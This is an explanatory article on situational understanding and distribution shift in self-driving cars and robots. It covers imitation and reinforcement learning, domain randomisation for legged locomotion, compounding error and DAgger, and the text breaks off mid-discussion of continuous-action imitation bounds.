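# Situational understanding and distribution shift in robots and self-driving cars

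## What are situational understanding and distribution shift?

Situational understanding is the ability to work out what is happening, which rules or customs apply, and what is likely to happen next, well enough to act appropriately. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a machine was trained on and those it meets in use. Both matter for robots and self-driving cars because these machines now move well but still misread scenes that people understand at a glance, such as a lane closed by cones, a school bus stopped to let children off, or a kitchen with its drawers in unexpected places. The idea of situational understanding grew out of research on human operators such as pilots, while distribution shift comes from statistics. Poor situational understanding and distribution shift overlap a good deal, but a machine can have either problem without the other.

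### How a machine learns to act

A learned function called a policy turns what such a machine senses into what it does next. In a car, the input is camera images, laser and radar readings and the car's own speed, and the output is steering and acceleration, or a path for the next few seconds. In a household robot, the output is the movement of joints and grippers. Engineers choose the policy's general form, which has millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure then sets those numbers from examples, called the training data, so engineers do not write the policy rule by rule.

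Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions of an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each recorded camera image is paired with what the human driver did, and training adjusts the policy's parameters until its actions match the driver's. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts without an expert's example to copy, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, such as a small gain for progress and a large loss for a collision. Training then makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers of driving models use both, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

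The choice affects which situations end up in the data. Recordings of competent drivers mostly contain situations that competent drivers get into. A simulator lets the policy make its own mistakes and learn from them, but only among the streets, weather and people that somebody has put into it.

### Three designs

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes most automated driving systems as still modular. Perception finds objects and free space, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Each module increasingly uses machine learning. Because the interfaces between modules are fixed, engineers can check or replace one module without re-examining the whole car.

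Errors add up along the chain. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists this weakness with two others: modules with inconsistent objectives and poor scaling to rare situations. For example, if the perception module has a category for pedestrians but none for people who direct traffic, it passes on "pedestrian, standing" when it detects someone directing traffic, and no later module can recover the missing information.

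An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network that maps raw sensor data directly to a path. It has no intermediate step that sorts objects into a fixed list of categories, so it does not have to discard the orange vest. But engineers can no longer see clearly why the car acted as it did, and without language they cannot easily give the system explicit instructions or connect it to general knowledge about the world.

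A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an attempt to supply that knowledge. Developers start with a model already trained on large amounts of images and text, add a part that outputs actions, and fine-tune the whole model on driving or robot tasks. They hope that facts common in ordinary text, such as that people in orange vests beside cones direct traffic, will carry over to the model's actions. However, a VLA has to reason and act at once, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* identifies the resulting delay as a difficulty for safety.

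### What understanding a situation takes

The most widespread account of situation awareness comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Ullrich and colleagues apply these levels to driving. Level 1 includes detecting and tracking objects, as well as perceiving the weather and time of day. Level 2 is interpreting how these things relate to each other and to the car's goals. Level 3 is predicting what other road users will do, which nobody can know for certain.

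To show how much the first two levels can differ, Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads on which perception reports a similar stretch of free space. On one road there is a school to the right and a waiting school bus to the left, and classes have just ended. Children may step out from between the parked vehicles, so even the legal speed may be too fast. It also matters whether today is a weekday or a holiday, which the car may not be able to tell from the objects in view. The other road is a highway with congestion in the right lane, where they think the car may use the open lane without further conditions. That is debatable, because careful drivers slow down beside a standing queue in case somebody pulls out. Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still better at weighing all of this together.

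Engineers also cannot confine understanding to a separate module between perception and planning. A car near a school should check the gaps between parked vehicles more closely, so understanding guides perception as well as depending on it. Prediction and planning overlap, because what other road users do depends partly on what the car does.

Knowing which rule or custom applies is a fourth demand. Endsley's scheme can include it under comprehension, but it deserves separate treatment because a machine can get every fact of a scene right and still not know the rule. Under Article 6 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the Vienna treaty on which many national traffic codes are based, the instructions of an official directing traffic take precedence over signs, lights, road markings and traffic regulations. A car that detects both a green light and an officer's raised arm will still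 drive on unless its policy reflects that order of precedence.

Custom is harder because most of it is unwritten. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) separate formal gestures, made by someone with authority, from informal ones, such as a pedestrian waving a car ahead. They add that the meaning of gestures can vary between countries and cultures, and that a limited training set will probably miss many of the variations.

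### What distribution shift is, formally

Write x for what the policy senses at some moment and y for the right action. Training examples come from a probability distribution p(x, y), and the cases the machine meets in use come from another, q(x, y). Any such distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is which action is right for that input. Distribution shift means that p(x, y) and q(x, y) differ, and it helps to identify which factor has changed.

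Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used the same term for different things and even gave it contradictory definitions. Their own definitions were written for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, but they also apply if y stands for an action. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same (q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x)). In concept shift, the right answer changes (q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x)).

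Covariate shift can harm a policy even though the right answer for each input stays the same. A perfect policy would be unaffected, but training determines a policy's behaviour only where there are examples, and elsewhere the policy extrapolates. In one illustration in the 2012 paper, the training inputs form two clusters, around −1.5 and 1.5, and the classifier learns a boundary between them. When the second cluster moves to 0.5, the learned boundary is no longer in the best place.

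Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest kind of shift that researchers had tackled. Their definition requires p(x) to stay fixed. They set aside cases in which both factors change, partly because these are rarer and partly because they considered them impossible to solve at the time. Such cases don't seem rarer in driving, since a car that crosses a border meets unfamiliar streets and unfamiliar rules at the same time. A looser definition is therefore more useful here. Concept shift is any case in which the same input calls for a different action than it did in training, whether or not p(x) has changed.

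Machines that act also face self-induced shift. A driving policy's output moves the car and so affects the policy's next input, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next. The inputs a policy π receives in use therefore follow a distribution q_π(x) that depends on π, while its training inputs depended on the actions of a human driver. A small steering error can bring the car to a position the human never occupied, where the training data don't show what to do. This has the form of a covariate shift, since the right action at each position hasn't changed, but it is caused by the policy's own errors and can occur even when the road, weather and traffic exactly match the training recordings.

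### One raised hand

A self-driving car may encounter a person standing in the road with one hand raised. If the person is a flagger, who directs traffic at roadworks, the car should stop and wait for a signal. If the person is a hitchhiker, the car should pass slowly and leave plenty of room. If the person is hurt and wants help, the car should stop at a safe distance and somebody should call an ambulance. Level 1 can produce the same output in all three cases: an upright adult, arm raised, forty metres away. The cases differ in the rest of the scene (cones, a rucksack, a car in the ditch), in what the person is likely to do next, and in whether the person has authority over traffic.

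Rulebooks partly settle what a raised hand means. The *Convention on Road Traffic* recommends that an official's upright arm mean "attention, stop". Under Caltrans' *Flagger Control* (2026), a chapter of California's traffic control manual, a flagger stops traffic by holding a STOP paddle in one hand and raising the palm of the other above the shoulder. The flagger should stand on the shoulder of the road or in the closed lane, and should enter a lane in use only after the traffic there has stopped. Where two directions share one lane, the manual bans signalling by hand alone, except by emergency responders at an incident and uniformed police. A bare hand raised in an open lane, in front of moving cars, is therefore better evidence that something has gone wrong than that the person is a flagger. Drivers notice the missing paddle even though most have never opened the manual.

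Suppose a policy learned about flaggers in daylight, from workers in orange vests. In use, it encounters a flagger at night, in snow, wearing yellow rain gear. This is covariate shift, because the images differ from those in training but the right action is still to stop.

The car could encounter concept shift in Japan. *Traffic rules*, a guide for residents from Japan's Ministry of Justice, tells pedestrians at a crosswalk to show that they mean to cross by raising a hand or looking at the driver. The driver should let them cross and may then go on. When a flagger raises a palm, however, the driver must wait until the flagger signals to go. A policy that had learned only the flagger's meaning would correctly brake for a pedestrian's raised hand in Japan, but would keep waiting for a signal after the crosswalk was empty.

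The right action can also change when no gesture has changed its meaning. A policy that sees only a close crop of a person might be unable to tell a flagger from a hitchhiker. In an invented example, 95 in 100 such figures are flaggers near city roadworks, but only 20 in 100 are on a country road. The chance that stopping and waiting is right for the same crop then falls from 0.95 to 0.20. Adding the cones, the paddle and the last ten seconds of video to the input removes most of the ambiguity, leaving mainly a change in how often each scene occurs. Situational understanding and distribution shift are therefore linked, because how much concept shift a machine faces depends partly on how much of the scene its policy takes in.

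Self-induced shift occurs when a policy's own actions lead to situations missing from its training data, even in a familiar place. For example, a policy brakes a little late, and the car stops three metres from a flagger, at an angle across the centre line. The flagger jumps back and waves both arms. Every driver in the training recordings stopped twenty metres away, so none of the recordings shows this view.

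Bossen and colleagues tested how well models read gestures in isolation. They showed eight short clips of one actor, filmed against a white wall, to three vision-language models that could run on a single graphics card. The test was zero-shot, meaning the models had no training or adjustment for the task. The models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed gestures and false alarms, were 0.14 to 0.39, against 0.70 for the human expert baseline. Eight clips is a very small sample, and these models from early 2025 are poor evidence about current ones. The human score also fell well short of 1, perhaps because the white wall removed the surroundings that people normally rely on.

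### New scenes and hard scenes

Distribution shift is a relation between two collections of situations, while difficulty is a property of a single scene, so an unfamiliar scene can be easier to judge than a familiar one. A lorry with a giant fibreglass lobster on its roof probably appears in no training set, but any driver knows to keep a normal distance from it. The street outside the school looks like thousands of other streets but is harder to judge. A detector of unfamiliar images might well flag the lorry and not the school street.

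In driving, difficult decisions now seem to hold systems back more than unfamiliar images do. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) argue that perception has improved greatly and that decisions in rare situations have long been the bottleneck. Alper Canberk of the robot maker Sunday Robotics made a similar distinction for home robots in a 2026 interview with the Florida television station WFTV. He said that many robots look capable in places they have been before but struggle in a new layout, and asked whether a model learns "transferable structure" or is "simply exploiting familiarity". Canberk has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes robots.

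### The long tail, the permitted domain and the tests

Rare situations are a problem because there are so many kinds of them. If each of a thousand kinds occurs once in a million miles, a car meets one of them every thousand miles on average. These many rare kinds of situation are called the long tail, and ordinary recordings contain few examples of them. Wagner and colleagues report that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used public collection of driving data. Their own collection, KITScenes LongTail, took two years to record and contains a thousand scenarios, including road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h.

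Developers can also limit the conditions a car will meet. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which an automated driving system is meant to work. A narrow ODD keeps q close to p by excluding, for example, snow, motorways or other cities, but it cannot exclude the person with the raised hand, who may appear on any street at any hour.

Researchers use two kinds of test to measure how well a driving policy performs. An open-loop test runs the policy on a recording and compares its output with what the human driver did, often by measuring the average distance between the two paths. A closed-loop test runs the policy in a simulator or on a road, where its actions change what it senses next. The open-loop test is easier to run, but it cannot reveal self-induced shift, because after each error the recording continues from where the human was.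 It also penalises a car for passing an obstacle on the left when the human passed on the right, even if both were safe.

Wagner and colleagues ran a driving model through simulated scenarios to check how well its distance error predicts its closed-loop driving score. The correlation was −0.45, where −1 would be perfect, so in a straight-line fit the error accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the score. Their own measure, which accepts several reasonable manoeuvres for each scene, had a correlation of 0.59 and accounts for about a third of the variation.

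## Why has robot locomotion improved faster than robot judgement?

Legged robots have improved quickly because engineers can list most of the ways real ground differs from simulated ground, vary those conditions during training and use the simulator to score the result. Nobody has such a list for questions of judgement, such as whether a robot may step on a surface or whether an object is rubbish, so robots cannot yet practise judgement the way they practise balance.

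### Two years of races

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half-marathon in the Beijing district of E-Town. Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reported that four finished within the four-hour limit, and Caixin Global's *Beijing's Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They'll Be Back* (2025) reported six finishers in all. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, with one fall and three batteries. A year later, a robot called Lightning, from the smartphone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The human record is about 57 minutes.

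The winning time in the robot 100 metres also fell by more than half in a year. It was 21.50 seconds at the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025). At the second Games, on 25 August 2026, a Tiangong Ultra ran the distance in 8.86 seconds, which ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. The winner of the next day's final ran 8.64 seconds, according to Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

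Better control policies are only part of the reason locomotion has improved faster. Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for an investment fund, said in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) that "locomotion is mostly solved", but he credited the robots' sprint records mainly to mechanical optimisation for a single task. Builders left out hands, wrists and many arm joints to save weight. The robots could not stop without crashing, and several, including the champion, ran into the padded barrier behind the finish line. Staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away on stretchers.

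People also did much of the navigating for the robot runners. In the 2025 half-marathon, a man with a signalling device on his back ran ahead of Tiangong Ultra, and operators steered most of the other robots by joystick. The winner of that year's 100 metres was the only fully autonomous competitor, according to *Guangdong humanoid robots sprint to victory at Beijing world games* (Wang, 2025).

By the 2026 half-marathon, about 40% of the robots navigated the course themselves, and the organisers favoured them by multiplying the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. A remote-controlled Honor robot that ran 48:19 was therefore given 57:59 and lost to the self-navigating Lightning. But ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) reported that Lightning hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and needed help from staff to finish.

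### How engineers train a robot to walk

Published research on four-legged robots is better evidence about the training method than the races are, because it describes the conditions the policy was trained in and those it faced afterwards. Most of this training takes place in simulation. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for the A1, a 12-kilogram robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The policy sets target angles for the robot's twelve joints a hundred times a second.

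Simulators can run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel, so experience builds up quickly, and falls don't damage a real robot. The main training run for RMA took about 24 hours on an ordinary desktop computer and covered 1.2 billion time steps. At a hundred time steps a second, that is about 139 days of continuous walking.

After every step t the simulator calculates a reward r_t. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the expected sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less:

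J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t], where γ is a number below 1

In RMA, the policy earns reward for forward speed, up to 0.35 metres per second. Nine other terms subtract reward for things like drifting sideways, wasting energy, landing hard and letting a foot slip. This reward is dense, meaning nearly every movement changes the score, whereas a sparse reward might arrive only when the robot reached its goal. When the penalties were at full strength from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still, so Kumar and colleagues began with small penalties and raised them gradually.

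A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so engineers vary its properties during training to make the real world fall within the range the robot has practised. This is called domain randomisation. Kumar and colleagues trained a robot on randomly generated uneven ground, varying friction from 0.05 to 4.5, the load on the robot's back from 0 to 6 kilograms and the strength of its motors from 90% to 110% of normal. The simulator drew new values about every two and a half seconds on average, so the ground could become slippery in the middle of a walk. Engineers can also vary the delay between a command and the motor's response, though this study did not.

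Domain randomisation alone tends to produce an overcautious policy, because the policy must cope with every floor without knowing which one it is on. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, dealt with this by training two policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The first, a teacher, receives privileged information, which means facts that the simulator knows exactly but a real robot cannot measure. These include the friction, the contact forces and the height of the ground at nine points around each foot. The second policy, a student, receives only a recent history of joint and body movements, and learns to imitate the teacher by minimising

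L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

Here a is the student's action, l is its internal summary of the terrain, and the bars mark the teacher's versions. To match the teacher, the student has to infer the terrain from how its legs have just moved. When Lee and colleagues tried to train such a policy by reinforcement learning without a teacher, it failed to learn in a reasonable time. They also adjusted the difficulty during training, favouring terrain that the policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) credits them with first showing that privileged learning worked for four-legged walking and that it beat conventional controllers on rough ground.

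RMA lets a robot adapt while walking. During training, one network compresses 17 facts about the robot and the ground into eight numbers, which the walking policy uses to adjust its gait. Those facts are unknown on the real robot, so a second network estimates the eight numbers from the last half second of movement. If a foot slips, the leg moves differently from what the policy commanded, which changes the estimate and therefore the gait.

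Kumar and colleagues tested several policies in simulation, under conditions slightly beyond the training ranges. The adaptive policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 62.4% for domain randomisation alone. A policy given the true values of those conditions succeeded in 76.2%, so using half a second of history closed about four fifths of the gap between domain randomisation and full knowledge of the conditions.

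The robots in both projects were blind. Lee and colleagues described the limitation: "If the machine is commanded to walk off a cliff, it will." Miki and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added perception of the terrain to a blind walking policy. The review *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) explains that snow and tall grass can mislead a robot's sensors, so their network also learns how much to rely on them.

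More recent systems combine many skills. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a single policy that handles stairs, hurdles, gaps, stepping stones and fallen branches using only the robot's onboard sensors and computer. The robot briefly reaches 6 metres per second when it drops from a height. Such a robot can detect an edge and choose a foothold, which partly solves the problem of the cliff.

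### A floor inside the range and a floor outside it

Friction illustrates how domain randomisation works and what its limits are. The friction coefficient μ is the largest sideways force a foot can exert before it slides, divided by the force pressing the foot down. On level ground, a robot can therefore speed up or slow down by at most μ × 9.8 metres per second every second.

Suppose the A1 walks onto an office floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, which is within the training range of 0.05 to 4.5 and allows an acceleration of up to 5.9 metres per second squared. The policy wasn't trained on this particular floor, but it was trained on floors that were slightly more and slightly less slippery, and the right way to walk changes smoothly between them.

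Suppose the robot walks onto wet ice with a friction coefficient of 0.03, which limits its horizontal acceleration to about 0.3 metres per second squared. Even the gentlest push-off that the policy needed on its most slippery training floor could make the feet slide. The policy has to extrapolate, and the robot may fall. Engineers can fix this just by lowering the bottom of the training range to 0.02 and training for another day.

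A value inside the range can also be rare in training. If the simulator draws friction evenly between 0.05 and 4.5, only about 3% of the values fall below 0.2, so the policy gets little practice on slippery floors. Engineers can correct this too, by drawing low values more often.

Real robots have also coped with conditions outside their training range. The A1 carried 12 kilograms, twice the largest load in its training, and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its training included no stairs. The percentages are uncertain because the indoor tests used only five trials per condition. ANYmal trained only on rigid ground, yet it walked through mud, snow and running water. Two ANYmals also completed four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition, and the walking policy never failed.

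A likely reason is that new ground affects a walking robot in only a few ways. A foot may sink, stick, slide or catch on something, and each disturbs the legs much as uneven or slippery simulated ground does. The simulated training therefore covered most of mud's effects on the legs, even though it did not include mud.

### Why judgement has no such list

In walking, too, the right action can depend on something the robot can't observe directly, such as how slippery the floor is. The same joint angles may require a firm push on concrete and a gentle one on ice, so a policy that received only a single reading would face something like concept shift. Half a second of movement is usually enough to tell the two floors apart. The robot gets this information just by walking, because its feet slip on ice.

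A delivery robot can use friction, slope and softness to predict whether it would stay upright on a freshly sown flower bed, a strip of wet concrete or a picnic blanket. Whether it may cross them depends on who owns them, what they are for, what somebody has just done to them and how urgent the errand is. For example, a firefighter may run through the flower bed, and a removal crew may have laid a blanket on the floor so that people would walk on it. Engineers could add each of these facts to the simulator, but only after somebody had thought of it.

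Training on even a long list of situations would not improve a robot's judgement the way training on a range of friction values improves its walking. In their terrain training, Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that a policy trained on some terrains will also manage terrains with similar parameters. With judgement, similar inputs can have opposite answers, so practising on thousands of receipts doesn't settle what to do with another one. A crumpled receipt for a sandwich is rubbish, but a crumpled receipt for a washing machine may be the owner's only proof of purchase.

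Judgement is also harder to score than locomotion. A simulator can calculate whether a cleaning robot lifted a paper cup off a desk without spilling it, but not whether the robot should have thrown the cup away, because that depends on whether somebody is still drinking from it or keeps pens in it. A person has to supply the right answer for each kind of case, and in real use the correction may come too late to help. If a robot throws away the receipt for a washing machine, for example, the owner may not miss it until the machine breaks down.

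Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by narrowing the job. A factory can decide that anything left on the floor at night is rubbish, so the robot only has to follow that rule. A family can't easily do the same, because there may be a half-finished jigsaw on the living-room floor.

### What a dance routine leaves out

In February 2026 Unitree's humanoids performed martial arts and backflips alongside human dancers at China's Spring Festival Gala. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) explains that such a performance is weak evidence that robots can do useful work, because a dancing robot has to correct its balance, but its movements are choreographed in advance and its surroundings hardly react.

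Most physical work involves objects that react when handled. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to being gripped. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University makes a similar point about laundry in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Unlike a finish line, which stays where it is, a T-shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and lifting one corner moves the rest.

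Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. A 2026 article in the Hindustan Times explains that a robot that has perfected a routine in simulation performs it like a blindfolded gymnast, which works until a kerb, a wall or a small child gets in the way. The routine is good evidence of the robot's motor control and balance, but little evidence of whether it would notice the child.

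Observers easily misjudge such demonstrations because they judge how hard a task is for a robot by how hard it is for a person. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, includes himself among them. He told Understanding AI that robots can do acrobatics that are very hard for people, while picking up a Coke can "turns out to be very, very difficult".

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that computers mastered tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, long before they could match a small child at seeing, moving and handling things. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to people even though they require a great deal of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard, but it may require less computation.

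Running robots complicate Moravec's paradox, which holds that skills that evolved long ago, such as running, are hard for machines. Recent progress seems easier to predict from whether engineers can simulate and score a task than from how old the skill is. Engineers can do both for chess and running, but not for tidying a desk, which most children can do.

### Will the same recipe work for hands?

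Optimists can point out that people once raised a similar objection to training robots to walk in simulation. Lee and colleagues note that before 2020 it was reasonable to believe such training was limited by what simulators could represent, and no simulator could represent mud or snow well. ANYmal, which was trained in simulation, still walked through both. Perhaps a robot hand won't need a perfect simulation of cloth either.

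Developers are also trying to make simulations messier. After a robot trips over a kerb, they can add random obstacles to its training simulations. A more ambitious approach uses world models, learned simulators that generate whole scenes as interactive video. According to the Hindustan Times, these still perform poorly in situations outside their own training data, so someone has to record those situations first.

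Some developers expect the remaining problems to be solved soon. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues that existing AI can plan complex tasks and that robots lack only reliable dexterity. He predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself, though his company stands to gain if investors agree with him.

Manipulation is improving. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household challenges, such as opening doors, peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them. But the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and were mostly four to ten times slower than a person.

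This result is also weak support for extending the locomotion method, because Physical Intelligence used a different one. Its researchers repeatedly guided a robot through each task by hand, then fine-tuned a model on the recordings. The sock task alone took 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, whereas the A1's training generated 139 days of simulated walking in one day. In January 2026, Holson published a harder list of tasks, including making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them.

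The recipe will probably carry over best to handling tasks that resemble walking. Engineers can list a cup's weight, its friction and the gripper's strength, and a slipping cup produces a signal as quickly as a slipping foot. Cloth will be harder because it takes far more numbers to describe the shape of a crumpled shirt. A robot trained this way might learn to pick up any cup on a desk, but it would still need another source of knowledge to tell which cups to throw away.

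## Why do small errors grow when a learned controller acts?

Recordings of human drivers or cleaners supply some of the knowledge that simulated practice leaves out, because the person has already judged each scene. But a policy that copies these recordings is prone to self-induced shift. After a small error puts the robot or car in a state that the recordings don't contain, the policy is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the recorded states. Researchers call this compounding error.

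### A van that had seen only good driving

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes one of the first neural networks to steer a real vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarser laser range image as input, and chose among 45 steering directions. After Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road images, it drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

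The simulator varied the van's position relative to the centre of the road, so the training images included off-centre views. Recordings of a competent driver contain few of these. Pomerleau warned that a network trained on real driving would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

He switched to real driving anyway, because the simulated images differed too much from real ones. For example, a network trained on gentle simulated curves became confused at a sharp one. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains how he supplied the missing examples. Software shifted each camera image to create 14 extra views, seven on each side of the van's real position, in steps of 25 centimetres up to 1.75 metres. It then adjusted the steering direction for each view. The network learned to follow a road from about five minutes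 of human driving, then drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

Long straight stretches caused a second problem, because the network could lose its ability to take curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 road scenes and replaced only 15 at a time, the ten that the network handled best and five others chosen at random.

Shifting images works for sideways drift because both the new view and the correction can be calculated from geometry. Shifted images can't show the network what happens when the van arrives at a junction too fast and other drivers react.

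### How one error can cost a whole drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from compounding errors can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a drive has T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 when the car is outside its lane. Let ε be the cloned policy's error rate, the average chance per step that it picks a different action from the expert, measured in the states the expert visits.

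The bound follows from looking at the first error. Until then, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert visits, and ε still describes it. Adding up the chances over T steps gives

chance of at least one error ≤ Tε

After the first error, ε no longer tells us anything, because the policy may be somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost on every remaining step, which is at most T. Multiplying the two gives

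J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost, π is the cloned policy and π\* is the expert.

If a learned controller has an error rate of 0.0001 and makes ten decisions a second, its chance of making any error in 100 seconds of driving (1,000 steps) is at most 10%. The expected number of extra steps outside the lane is at most 100. A classifier with the same error rate would average only 0.1 errors over 1,000 unrelated photographs.

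The policy reaches this bound only if all the risk falls on the first step and an error there ruins the whole drive. If the risk is the same at every step and no error is ever corrected, the expected cost is about 48. Real cars usually do better than either figure, because many small steering errors correct themselves or do no harm.

### Letting the learner drive

The obvious remedy is to collect training data in the states that the policy itself visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method for doing this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It has four steps:

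1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The learned policy performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The new examples join all the earlier ones.
4. A new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

After the last round, engineers keep the policy that performed best in validation. The expert can also sometimes take control in early rounds, when the learned policy would still spend much of its time in states that a better policy never reaches.

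The bound for a policy trained this way depends on how costly one error is to repair. Suppose the learned policy drives for a while and the expert then takes over for the rest of the task. Delaying the takeover by one step changes only one decision. If the policy chooses the expert's action at that step, the delay costs nothing, and otherwise it costs at most u, the extra cost of one wrong action when the expert handles everything afterwards. Adding up T such delays gives

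J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learned policy visits. With the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.1u. If the expert needs the equivalent of five bad steps to get the car back into its lane, u is 5 and the bound is 0.5, compared with 100 for cloning. If the first error sends the car off a cliff, u could be 1,000, which makes the bound 100, the same as for cloning.

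The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because an error rate of 0.0001 is harder to reach across the unusual states a learner visits than along an expert's path. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT.

Far fewer rounds were enough in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. Ross and colleagues trained policies to steer from the game's images, using about 1,000 examples per lap. Plain cloning didn't improve with more training laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got Mario stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so the recordings had no examples of getting past an obstacle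 at close range.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally serious, which can lead it to choose a bad policy. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of a car on a road along a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight, which is easy to copy. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert at almost every step.

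Another drawback is the time it takes the expert to say what they would have done in thousands of situations that the learner created. On a real road, someone also has to keep the learner from hitting anything.

### When can cloning avoid the penalty?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that the gap between cloning and interactive methods such as DAgger is smaller than researchers had thought. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use in training. It penalises a policy by log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's actual action. They then asked how much extra cost remains after n recorded drives, instead of starting from a given error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

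extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

|Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and R is the largest possible total cost of a drive. The extra cost depends on the number of steps, T, only through R. If each step can have a cost of up to 1, R equals T, so the extra cost grows in proportion to T.

Foster and colleagues improve the bound by directly limiting the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a drive, whereas Ross and Bagnell add up the chance of error at every step. The learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. Accuracy in training therefore carries over to use without an extra factor of T.

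The older bound is still correct for a fixed ε, but the newer one lowers the estimate of how much data a longer task needs. Keeping the total extra cost constant on a drive twice as long takes about twice as many demonstrations, instead of the four times as many implied by the older analysis.

Foster and colleagues' result for cloning assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the set of candidate policies includes the expert's own, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Nearly all practical systems meet the third assumption. The quadratic penalty can return if each time step has its own policy or if the expert's choices are partly random. When the expert's choices are partly random, the worst-case penalty applies to interactive methods too.

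### Why steering is harder to copy than words

A driving policy will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle as the expert, whereas a language model can choose exactly the same word as a person. If the expert steered 2.00 degrees and the policy steers 2.01, that counts as an error in the bounds above. The bound is then useless, because the error rate ε is close to 1 and εT² is about a million for a drive whose total cost can be at most 1,000.

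Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of each error instead, and found that small errors can grow exponentially. They constructed a family of problems in which the learner's error in use is at least proportional to

1.05^T × (error on the expert's data)

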